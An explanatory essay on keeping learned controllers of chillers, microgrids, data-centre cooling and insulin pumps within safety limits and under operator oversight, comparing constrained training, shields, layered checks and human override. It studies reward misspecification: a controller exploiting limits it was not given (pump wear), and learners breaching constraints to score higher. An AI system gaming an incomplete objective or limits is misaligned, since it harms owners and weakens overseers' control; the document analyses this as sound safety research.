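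A chiller controller that retrains every night has no final policy, only intermediate ones. If one of them finds a way to save energy by running warmer, the multiplier on the temperature limit will still reflect the old trade-off, and the controller will breach the limit until the multiplier adjusts.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy near the budget. CPO calculates a new multiplier from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the old one. It uses recent runs to estimate how small changes to the policy would alter the expected reward and cost. These estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so CPO searches only the area within a set distance δ of it, called the trust region. CPO then looks there for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays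 within budget. If no policy there is within budget, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. Finally, it checks the proposed step against the recorded runs and shortens it until the estimates meet the limit.

Achiam and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound on the next policy's cost, for an idealised version of the update:

J_c(next policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from following the new policy for one step. The bound can be very loose. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the second term is about 140. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

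The algorithm did far better than that in the tests. In the two simplest tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while the method that adjusts its multiplier often went over or fell well short. In most of the tests, Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding a penalty for states from which a learned predictor expected the robot to become unsafe soon. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

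### What the benchmarks found

The first common test for such algorithms was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. In the paper that introduced it, Ray and colleagues tested three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker) on three jobs: reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and job had two versions with different densities of hazards, making 18 tasks in all. The layout changed in every run, and the limit was 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000.

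Ray and colleagues compared each method with PPO, a standard algorithm with no limits, and averaged the results over the 18 tasks. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had 2.6% of plain PPO's excess over the budget but earned only 24% of its reward. A Lagrangian version of another algorithm, TRPO, did somewhat better, with 1.8% of the excess and 33% of the reward. CPO earned 78% of the reward but had 59% of the excess, so it mostly failed to meet the limit, which contradicted the 2017 results. They attribute this failure to approximation errors on harder tasks, and they had also left out the failure predictor that gave the original CPO its margin.

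The walking robot had the worst results. Without limits, it learned to walk and earned high rewards. PPO with a multiplier brought it almost within budget, but its reward rounded to 0.0. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and trained each one three times per task, and they warn that better tuning might help.

They also point to a more basic problem. Many of these algorithms learn only from their latest experience, so they have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. This is harmless in a simulator, but an accurate simulator is itself a model of the plant. A plant without a model good enough for a shield is unlikely to have an accurate simulator, and without one the learner would have to breach limits in the real building. Su and colleagues report that training on real systems is rare and mostly confined to low-risk uses such as building energy management.

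*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) moved the test from robots to industry, training five constrained learning algorithms on nine planning and control problems from power systems, chemical plants and supply chains. The problems contain no randomness, so conventional optimisation software could calculate the best reward possible without breaking a limit. The table compares that reward with the result of TRPO with a multiplier, one of the two strongest algorithms overall. Negative rewards are costs, and the last column gives the total charge for broken limits, in units that differ between tasks.

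| Simulated task | Best possible reward | TRPO with a multiplier | Charge for broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run three air compressors and schedule their repairs | −1,222 | −1,273 | 19.85 |
| Switch five generators on and off to meet a day's demand | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.19 |
| Manage stock in a supply chain | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Run generators and batteries on a small grid | −54,173 | −90,265 | 0.02 |
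| Blend raw materials to a specification | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Schedule batches in a chemical plant | 364 | −12 | 71 |

On the compressors and generators, the learner came within about 11% of the best reward and breached the limits only slightly. On blending and batch scheduling, all five algorithms earned almost nothing or made a loss, and still broke the limits. Ramanujam and colleagues blame on-off decisions and irregular sets of permitted actions, both common in real plants. Some results also looked better than they were. On the compressor task, an algorithm called P3O beat the best reward possible within the limits by breaking them, with a charge of 752.

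A simulator can run these problems as often as training requires, which helps the learner, but anyone with an exact model could use the optimisation software instead. Ramanujam and colleagues want future algorithms to handle hard limits when choosing an action, instead of relying on soft penalties.

### One bad day in thirty

A learner that meets its budget exactly may still miss something the budget's author cared about. A budget of one minute of overheating a day is an average, so a controller meets it whether it overheats the water for one minute every day or runs perfectly for 29 days and then overheats the water for 30 minutes on the thirtieth. In an office, the single long episode might bring a few complaints, but in a data centre or an operating theatre it could do damage that thirty short ones would not.

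A constrained learner with a budget for breaches above zero may use a little of it in every run, so it can score poorly on a stricter measure that counts only runs with no breaches. In Goodall and Belardinelli's comparison of shields with CPO and PPO-Lag, PPO-Lag's probability of staying safe was zero on two tasks.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the budget account for bad days. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may exceed a threshold, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of days have over five minutes of overheating. A limit on conditional value at risk caps the average cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of days. Ray and colleagues describe both as extensions of the same framework. The table shows both applied to four patterns of overheating, with a five-minute limit on average overheating across the worst 5% of days.

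| Pattern | Average per day (limit 1 minute) | Days over 5 minutes (limit 1%) | Average of the worst 5% of days (limit 5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute every day | 1.0, passes | 0%, passes | 1.0, passes |
| 30 minutes, one day in 30 | 1.0, passes | 3.3%, fails | 20, fails |
| 5 hours, one day a year | 0.8, passes | 0.3%, passes | 16.4, fails |
| 15 hours, one day in ten years | 0.2, passes | 0.03%, passes | 4.9, passes |

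The chance constraint rules out half an hour of overheating once a month but not five hours once a year, because it counts bad days without measuring how bad they are. A limit on the average of the worst days rules out both, but still allows fifteen hours once a decade. Designers can tighten the percentages, but then the learner needs more data. The worst 5% of a year is only 18 days, and a controller that retrains daily behaves differently on each of them.

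Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, take another route and compare the learner with a policy that people already trust. In data-centre cooling, one of their motivating examples, that would be the rule-based program that has kept temperatures safe for years. They require, at every step h of every run, that

C_h ≤ (1 + a) × C*_h + b × h,

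where C_h is the learned controller's total cost so far, C*_h is what the rules would have cost by then under the same conditions, and a and b are allowances that the designer sets. Suppose the rules would have overheated the water for 10 minutes by noon, which is step 144 of the day. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.01 minutes, the learned controller may have overheated it for at most 11 + 1.44 = 12.44 minutes.

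The rules aren't running, so nobody can observe what they would have cost. Yang and colleagues solve this by limiting how far each command may stray from the one the rules would send in the current state. Their program calculates the allowed distance using how quickly the rules would absorb a disturbance and known bounds on how sharply the plant and the cost respond to a change of command. They prove that the limit then holds in every run, including the first ones, when the learner knows almost nothing. Larger allowances give the learner more room to earn reward.

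This is the only one of these repairs that rules out a single bad day, except when the rules would have had one too. If the rules would let the water overheat for an hour during a heatwave, the learned controller is allowed at least 66 minutes. The engineers also have to know bounds on the plant's response, though they don't need a full model. The guarantee comes from checking each command while the plant runs, so this repair is also a safety filter, built around the fallback.

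### The two approaches on one power system

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) tested a constrained learner against a shielded one. The study simulated an isolated village powered by a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators, using a year of real data on wind and demand. Every minute, the controller may start or stop a generator and sets how fast the battery charges or discharges. Its reward consists only of penalties for fuel use and battery wear.

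Supply must match demand every minute. A generator needs three minutes to warm up, must then run for at least half an hour, and takes five minutes to cool down. Its average output over its last 48 hours of operation must not exceed 70% of its rated capacity. Nekoei and colleagues gave each device its own shield, added one for the pair of generators, and put another above them for the whole system.

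The top shield checks whether the system could still recover after each command. It simulates the next nine minutes, assuming that demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record while the battery discharges at full power. During this time, a fallback starts generators. If the simulation ends in a shortage, the shield replaces the command with the closest one that would let the system recover.

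The shielded learner broke no limits and used 24% less fuel than a copy of a rule-based policy now in industrial use, with similar battery wear. The constrained learner had no look-ahead check and relied on two multipliers, one for mismatches between supply and demand and one for overloaded generators. It also learned to avoid shortages but burned more fuel than the shielded learner. A third learner, with an ordinary penalty in place of the check, used more fuel than the shielded one and still sometimes left the village short of power. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties make learners too cautious, and observed penalized learners keeping generators running longer than necessary.

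The result weakens the argument that only a learner with the limit in its training can plan around it. The shielded learner trained with the shield in place, so the shield's corrections were part of how the plant behaved, and it learned to plan with them. Nekoei and colleagues also tried penalizing the learner for each intervention by the shield, which should have taught it to stay further from the limits, but it performed worse than the learner trained without the penalty.

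The study also weakens the argument from missing models, though less. The shield didn't need to predict wind or demand, only to know how fast they had ever changed. The 48-hour limit is an average, but it didn't require a learner that trades breaches against reward. The shield kept a running record of each generator's output and enforced the average as a hard limit. However, the shields' models of the battery and generators matched the simulated devices exactly, which wouldn't happen in a real plant, and a building full of people has no equivalent of a generator's data sheet. The study tested only one constrained algorithm in its main comparison.

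Training a learner to respect limits can be combined with a fixed check. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) studies mobile-phone networks in which each base station has an energy budget. It trains the controllers with multipliers on average energy use, then enforces the budgets strictly in operation by forcing a station to stay off when it has too little energy left for another step. This check is off during training so that the controllers can learn from going over budget. For a chiller plant, the same division would leave comfort to the learned budget and the limits that protect the machines to a fixed check. Su and colleagues say that most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant, so there the fixed check would have to enforce most of them.

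## The view from operation: layered limits and override

Shields and constrained training each rely mainly on one mechanism, and researchers have tested both mostly in simulation. Google and Trane used learned controllers to run real cooling plants. They applied several limits at once, none of which had to be perfect, and let operators take back control at any time. On this view, people stay in control because they set the limits and can take over whenever they like, without having to approve each command or even understand it.

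Part of the case for several limits is that independent checks rarely miss the same unsafe command. If each check misses one in 100 and their failures are unrelated, three in a row miss one in a million. But if all three rely on the same wrong temperature reading, they miss the same commands, and together they are little better than one. How differently the layers can fail therefore matters more than how many there are.

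The exit lets an operator withdraw the controller because a pump sounds strange, even without knowing what is wrong, whereas an automatic shield enforces only rules that someone wrote in advance. But the exit works this way only if an operator is there to notice the problem.

### From recommendations to direct control at Google

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling plants in Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work. In August 2018, Google announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly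 in several data centres.

This is Google's account of what its own staff wanted, but the complaint is plausible. The direct controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Checking each one for two minutes would take a person 9.6 hours a day. Someone with that workload would probably approve almost everything, so a veto over every command can be weaker than it looks. Google's operators gave up that veto but kept control of the limits and the ability to exit automatic control.

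Every five minutes, a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors goes to a program in the cloud. Neural networks in the program predict how different combinations of commands would affect future energy use and temperature. The program picks the combination that uses the least energy while meeting the safety limits, and sends it back to the data centre. The local control system checks the commands against its own limits before carrying them out.

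### Google's eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that surround this cycle.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards candidate commands in which the program has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks the chosen commands in the cloud against limits that the operators defined, then again on site against the local system's own limits |
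| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the physical plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits while the controller runs |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant into a neutral state if the controller breaches a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes when control passes from one system to another |
| Rules as backup | Runs the plant on the old rules after the learned controller is withdrawn |
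| Human override | Lets an operator end AI control at any time and overrules any command from the controller |

The on-site check depends least on the learner. It has its own limits, so it would still work if bad training had spoiled the networks in the cloud. The uncertainty estimate depends on those networks, and so does the cloud check when a limit applies to a future temperature. If the networks were confidently wrong, both could let the same bad command through, and the on-site check, the monitoring and the operators would have to catch it.

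The automatic failover starts only after a breach, as the handback in the Trane trials did. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much margin the operators left between the limit and the point at which servers would be harmed.

The strongest part of Google's case for human control is that the operators who supervised the data centres wrote some of the limits, namely the list that the cloud program had to respect. Google also kept the controller within a narrower range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for safety and reliability, though it planned to widen that range as the technology matured.

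### What Google's figures measure

The 2018 figures are for energy used per ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kilowatts. At launch, cooling under the direct controller used 12% less energy per ton than the historical baseline, and nine months later it used about 30% less. If a plant had needed 0.60 kilowatts per ton before, it would have needed about 0.53 at launch and 0.42 nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period.

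The better-known 40% reduction in cooling energy, which Evans and Gao reported in 2016, came from the recommendation system. People carried out that system's commands, so the figure is not a starting point or target for the later 30%, which came from a different system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that the 40% claim has been criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

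Google also produced the evidence for the 30% figure, by comparing the controller with the plants' own past performance. Dividing by the amount of cooling corrects for busier or quieter periods, but not for the weather or for repairs made in the meantime. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed that the system learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which lowered the energy needed for cooling. This improved how the plant runs, but it also shows how much the result can depend on the season.

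The record of breaches and overrides matters more than the energy figures for judging whether people stay in control. Gamble and Gao describe the system as operating safely and dependably, but they don't report how often it broke a limit, failed over, or had an operator take back control of the plant. If nobody used the override in nine months, the controller may have behaved well, or nobody may have been watching closely enough to object.

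Later publications fill in only part of this. Luo and colleagues, who included DeepMind and Google staff, wrote in 2022 that the core algorithm in the Trane trials was similar to the one that cooled Google's data centres. They cite the 2018 announcement for the data-centre system and report no later results from that system.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts the Trane trials as field evidence for reinforcement learning but doesn't count Google's data centres. He would need a public first-hand source showing that Google's controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, which forecasts the result of each option with a model and picks the best. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict energy and temperature, which could fit either method. Either way, the controller learned from data and so needed limits, but outsiders know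 rather little about it, even though it is the best-known learned controller in industry.

### One decision in the Trane trials

Luo and colleagues published much more detail. Every five minutes, their controller scores a large set of candidate commands with ten neural networks, drops those predicted to break a limit and usually sends the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Each network takes 50 sensor readings and 12 commands as inputs, and predicts energy use and 24 sensor readings that have a limit.

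Even with only four values for each adjustable setting, there are about 10 million possible combinations. Applying the 59 limits on commands while building the combinations cuts this to about 100,000. Most of the candidates are close to the current settings, and a few are further away. The program has to decide within about a minute, while the readings are still fresh.

The program uses the spread of the ten predictions in opposite ways for ordinary and exploratory decisions. Suppose the networks predict that candidate A will draw 400 kilowatts, with a spread of 5, and that candidate B will draw 395, with a spread of 20. For an ordinary decision, the program adds the spread, so A scores 405 and B scores 415, and it picks A, the safer choice. For an exploratory decision, it subtracts the spread, so A scores 395 and B scores 375. B is then the more likely choice, because trying it might reveal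 a way to run the plant with less power.

Engineers also limited the learned controller by making some decisions without it. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours. Stopping one required predicting whether the others could handle the load for that long, but the controller's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to set the number of running chillers, and the learned controller chose the remaining settings. They left the order in which chillers rotated out of the experiment because it changes only every few weeks.

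Rawat finds that other industries also give the learner a narrow job. In Meta's advertising system, the learner tunes the parameters of an existing bidding controller, and only the tuned controller goes into service. A Chinese hotel chain used a learner to recommend an average room discount, which its managers already knew how to think about, while a conventional optimiser allocated the rooms. A learner with a narrow job has fewer ways to go wrong, and people can compare its recommendations with what they would have done.

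The Trane networks still needed close supervision. Early versions made no use of the commands when predicting energy use. Because the old rules had rarely varied their commands, a network could predict well on average from the sensor readings alone, without learning how the controller's choices affected energy use. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. Their remedies included choosing the networks' inputs by hand and training only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the rules had produced about ten times as much data.

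This supports the operators' view in that the layers around the networks gave engineers time to find a serious fault. It also weakens that view, because finding the fault took specialists with access to the networks. An operator watching temperatures and pumps could have seen poor results but could not have told that the controller had not learned the effects of its own commands.

### Three months of alternating days

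The university plant in the Trane trials cooled several buildings, and the commercial building housed a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months and covered a change of season.

At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and patterns of use. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller might still have been affecting the plant. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and weighted each group by the time the plant had spent in it. For example, if the learned controller saved 15% in mild hours that made up 60% of the time, and 5% in hot hours that made up the other 40%, its overall saving would be 11%.

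The measured savings were about 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial building. Engineers had tuned the rules at both sites while preparing for the trials, so the learned controller was compared with better rules than many plants have. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days, the machines ran close to capacity, which left less to optimise. Some of the savings came from rebalancing the machines. The controller often ran the cooling tower harder to make colder water for the chillers, which then needed less power.

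The savings at one site grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks improved with more data, but that software fixes and autumn weather may also have helped. They couldn't separate these explanations because three months was too short to run different versions side by side. The gains can therefore be credited only to the combination of networks, hand-written rules and continual repairs by engineers, and they don't show how a controller left to retrain itself would have performed.

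The results on limits are more modest. Averaged over one of the trials, the learned controller met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did. The rules also broke some limits, partly because people had never had to write such limits down before and at first set a few of them too tightly. Luo and colleagues claimed that the controller kept occupants as comfortable as before while using less energy, not that it never breached a limit.

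During the trials, engineers sometimes discovered a fault in the incoming data only by watching the controller closely, or because the plant had disengaged the controller and returned to the rules. The handback thus protected the building and alerted the engineers to a problem. In at least one case, the controller had learned to work around a miscalibrated sensor, which an operator might not have noticed from the temperatures alone.

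The alternating days helped people keep control in another way. The rules ran the plant every second day, with about 90 handovers in three months, so everyone involved had recent evidence that the fallback worked and the operators practiced with it regularly. In a permanent installation, the rules might not run for a year. A company that wanted the same assurance would have to schedule days on the old rules and give up some savings.

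### Other data centres

Google has also published a more technical study of a different part of its cooling, *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018). The program in this study controlled temperature and airflow on a server floor, where fans push air across coils of cold water and on to the machines. It learned a simple model of the floor from a few hours of cautious exploration, then used the model to plan ahead within limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that this reduced cost by 17.9% and calls the result rigorously documented. Because the controller plans with an explicit model, engineers can compare its predictions with what the floor does, which is easier than interpreting a policy that maps readings directly to commands.

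*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further in avoiding live exploration. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed record of past operation, so the controller doesn't have to try uncertain commands on the running plant. In tests at a production data centre, the controller saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy. The paper reports about 2,000 hours of experiments without a breach of a safety limit. That is strong evidence for the period covered, but rare faults can take longer than 2,000 hours (83 days) to appear.

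In a third case, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) add another layer of checks by testing each command in a digital twin before the plant carries it out. The twin is a simulation that engineers keep matched to the plant with live sensor data. Their study, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, has co-authors at Alibaba. Several learned controllers each propose a command, the twin simulates the consequences, and the program moves any unsafe command to the nearest safe one. The program then selects the best candidate, and an expert can approve it, change it or fall back on a more conservative controller.

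The expert's check is optional. If experts had to approve every command, they would face the workload that Google's operators said made the 2016 system tiresome. If they checked only unusual cases, somebody would have to define what counted as unusual, and in practice the twin would determine which commands a person saw.

Zhang and colleagues report a saving of 4.09% over standard rules. Throughout the evaluation, the air entering the servers stayed between 18 and 27°C, and its humidity between 30 and 60%. They obtained these results in the twin, which they had calibrated with data from a real data centre, without letting the controllers run the plant. The twin's average error for the total power of the cooling plant was 1.86%, so the saving was a little over twice the error. Some of that error probably cancels out, because they used the same twin to evaluate both the rules and the learned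 controllers. Still, the study is better evidence for testing commands in advance than for how the controllers would perform in operation.

| System | What the figure measures | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, direct control | Energy per ton of cooling, against the plants' own past | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Google server floor | Cooling cost | 17.9% |
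| Trane trial, university | Plant energy, against tuned rules on alternate days | 9% |
| Trane trial, commercial building | Plant energy, against tuned rules on alternate days | 13% |
| Production data centre, offline learning | Cooling energy | 14–21% |
| Data centre with a digital twin | Simulated cooling energy, against standard rules | 4.09% |

The figures in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The 9% at the university is the smallest saving from a real plant, but the controller there was compared with rules that engineers had already tuned.

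Evidence from real plants is scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) reviewed 28 studies of data-centre control methods. Eighteen had been tested only in simulation or on replayed records, two on a test rig or in the field, and three in a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate. Most of the production evidence came from companies that run data centres rather than from universities. These companies have the plants and the operators, but they also choose which results to publish, and they are unlikely to publish a paper about a controller that an operator switched off because it performed badly.

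### What operators trust

Surveys of data-centre operators give some idea of how the argument looks to the people who would use an override. Zhang and colleagues cite the annual survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, in which the share of respondents who trusted decisions made by AI fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the fall largely to growing awareness of AI's limitations, including new points of failure and decisions whose basis operators can't see. The Uptime Institute (2026) reports in its latest survey, published in July, that expectations of AI are still shifting, so the 2024 figure may not describe opinion today.

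Trust also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. A summary in GIXtools' *Data center survey* reports that operators' confidence varied considerably with the application. Asked about benefits, 58% of respondents named greater efficiency and 51% a lower risk of human error. According to IEEE Spectrum, the most established use of AI in data centres is predictive maintenance, which uses equipment readings to anticipate faults. Such a program can make a wrong prediction without sending any commands to the plant.

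These surveys don't refute the companies' argument. The question about trust concerned AI decisions in general, not a controller with eight safety mechanisms and an off switch. Google's operators asked for the system to have direct control after working with its recommendations, while a survey respondent may never have used such a system. Trust may also have fallen because operators had learned more about the technology, which would make them better supervisors. But a company that cites operators as the last safeguard can't treat their doubts as a problem of attitude. Operators who don't trust the controller may switch it off so often that it never recovers its cost.

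The exit also works only if enough people know how to use it. Two-thirds of operators struggle to recruit or keep staff, according to IEEE Spectrum's report on Uptime's 2025 survey, and the 2026 survey still lists staff shortages among the industry's constraints. A learned controller appeals to short-staffed sites because it takes over routine work, but those sites also have fewer people who can notice when it goes wrong or who remember how to run the plant without it.

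### An insulin pump that starts from body weight

In medicine, the operator may be the patient. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages organs over the years, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that a person may become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness.

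Most automated insulin pumps start from doses that a clinician has worked out for the patient, and the patient estimates the carbohydrate in each meal. The iLet, a pump made by Beta Bionics, starts from body weight alone. It takes readings from a glucose sensor, decides every dose and keeps adapting its dosing to the patient, so it is self-tuning. At mealtimes, the patient tells it only whether the meal is the usual size, larger or smaller.

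The user has few of the controls that a chiller operator has. The user can choose among three glucose targets and announce meals, but can't set a background dose or order an extra one to correct a high reading. The manufacturer fixes the other limits, which the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed before it cleared the device in 2023. The user can always take the pump off and go back to injections, but that depends on knowing the right doses, which a person who has relied on the pump for a year may no longer know.

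*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) tested the device for 13 weeks in 326 people aged 6 to 79. The researchers randomly assigned 219 to the iLet and 107 to standard care, which meant any insulin delivery method plus a continuous glucose monitor. The main measure was haemoglobin A1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the previous two to three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. After adjustment for differences between the groups, A1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet, a worthwhile improvement for people who had also stopped counting carbohydrates.

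The groups did not differ significantly in the time spent with glucose below 54 milligrams per decilitre, a dangerously low level. Severe hypoglycaemia, in which a person needs someone else's help, is rarer and harder to measure. The rate was 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care, or about ten episodes among the 219 iLet users and three among the other 107 people over 13 weeks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), but there were too few episodes to show whether the iLet raised the risk.

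The trial therefore gives good evidence that the device controls glucose better on average, but much weaker evidence about severe hypoglycaemia, the event a hard limit on insulin most needs to prevent. Users can't be relied on to prevent it by exiting automatic control. A chiller operator can watch the water warm for several minutes before deciding to step in, but severe hypoglycaemia can leave a person too confused to act, or come while they are asleep. Unless an alarm wakes the user or someone else in time, the pump's own limits have to work without an operator.

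## The view that limits move the judgement somewhere harder to see

An iLet user depends on limits that other people chose before the pump went on sale. Sceptics think everyone around a bounded learned controller is in a similar position. Google's claim that its operators keep control of the boundaries doesn't satisfy them, because setting a boundary takes judgement too. A few people make that judgement early on, and it then looks like a plain number in a settings file.

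The sceptics make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that a designer's judgement in advance replaces an operator's judgement on the spot. The second is that a controller can sacrifice whatever the limits leave out. The third is that people can keep the formal right to oversee a controller after losing the ability to do so.

### Judgement made in advance

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants that ran on fixed programs. She observed that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in operation. Operators are also left with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support.

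Suppose a facility manager decides in March that chilled water may reach 45°F. One afternoon in August, the operator knows the third-floor clinic is full and one of its fans has failed. The controller can't sense either problem and supplies water at 44.8°F. An operator running the plant by hand would make the water colder for a few hours. If only the manager can change the limits, this operator must either accept 44.8°F or return the whole plant to the old rules.

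Taking over is also hard. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who steps in suddenly has had no such preparation, and something has probably already gone wrong. Skills fade with disuse, and even a motivated person can't watch a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The owner also installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator. The operator therefore has no good basis for rejecting its decisions, and Bainbridge called judging them an impossible task.

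Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If scale builds up in a chiller, a learned controller might run the cooling tower harder and keep the water at 44°F. The operator then sees a normal temperature until the tower has no capacity left.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She also argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A controller that compares thousands of candidate commands at each step can't meet that condition. Three decades later, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies she described persisted.

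*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related problem in law, where regulators worried about an algorithm often respond by adding a person. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want the law to regulate the whole system, because a person and a machine together create problems that neither has alone.

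They also object to the usual definition of a human in the loop, which covers only someone involved in one specific decision. The envelope designer influences every decision without taking part in any of them. Under the definitions in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), the designer is closer to a "human in command", who determines how the system works at a high level, while the operator is "on the loop", supervising and stepping in when necessary. A law that required someone on the loop would cover the chiller plant's operator but leave the manager's 45°F limit unexamined.

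Defenders of learned controllers reply, with good reason, that fixed rules hide their designers' judgement too. Bainbridge's examples came from plants without learned controllers. Any operator can look up the rule that starts a second pump at 47% of design flow, but the reason for choosing 47% rather than 55% may have been known only to an engineer who has since left. In the Trane trials, by contrast, people wrote the limits down. A manager can read such a list in an hour, discuss it with tenants and keep the old versions, which nobody can do with an experienced operator's habits.

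But a patient reader can work out from a set of rules what the plant will do, while a list of limits shows only what the controller may not do. Which of the many permitted commands it chooses depends on the reward, the training data and the networks. The sceptics are therefore right that the judgement moves. It becomes harder to see unless the owner also writes down the reward and the test for new versions, and lets the people affected read them.

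### What the limits leave out

Anyone can check a listed limit, but a missing one has to be noticed by someone first. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, since both struggle to specify everything they want in terms someone else can carry out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this difficulty mathematically. A person wants more of each of L features of the world, but physical constraints make it impossible to have more of everything. The person gives a robot a reward that covers only J of these features (J < L), and the robot keeps increasing that reward.

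They first prove that if the robot settles in some final state, every feature missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the reward does cover. That would increase the reward, so the state wouldn't be final.

A second theorem shows that, under two conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's well-being below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or unacceptable to the person. The second is that a feature missing from the reward can fall far enough. The result holds whichever features the reward covers, as long as it leaves some out.

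The losses may come late, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is scored, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no score can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, which started from high diversity and well-being, the total rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly.

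The same thing can happen in a chiller plant while the controller stays within every limit. Suppose the controller earns reward only for saving electricity and has two limits: the supply water must not exceed 45°F, and the flow through each running chiller must stay at or above 60% of its design value. Nobody set a limit on pump starts, which strain the motor and the seals. Say each start costs $1 in eventual repairs and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The controller has four ways to run the pumps.

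| Way of running the pumps | Starts per day | Hottest water (limit 45°F) | Lowest chiller flow (limit 60%) | Electricity per day | Electricity plus wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 4 | 44.0°F | 80% | 5,000 kWh | $504 |
| Occasional switching | 20 | 44.4°F | 72% | 4,800 kWh | $500 |
| Frequent switching | 60 | 44.9°F | 63% | 4,700 kWh | $530 |
| Near-constant switching | 100 | 45.2°F | 61% | 4,650 kWh | $565 |

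The controller discards near-constant switching because the water gets too warm. Of the other three options, it picks frequent switching, which uses the least electricity. Both limits hold all day, no alarm sounds, and the monthly report shows a 6% energy saving. But the owner is $26 a day worse off than under the old rules. Occasional switching would have saved $4 a day.

An engineer who spots the problem can add a limit of 20 starts a day, and the controller will then switch only occasionally. The Trane engineers capped chiller switching in the same way. This fix works for any quantity that somebody thinks to limit.

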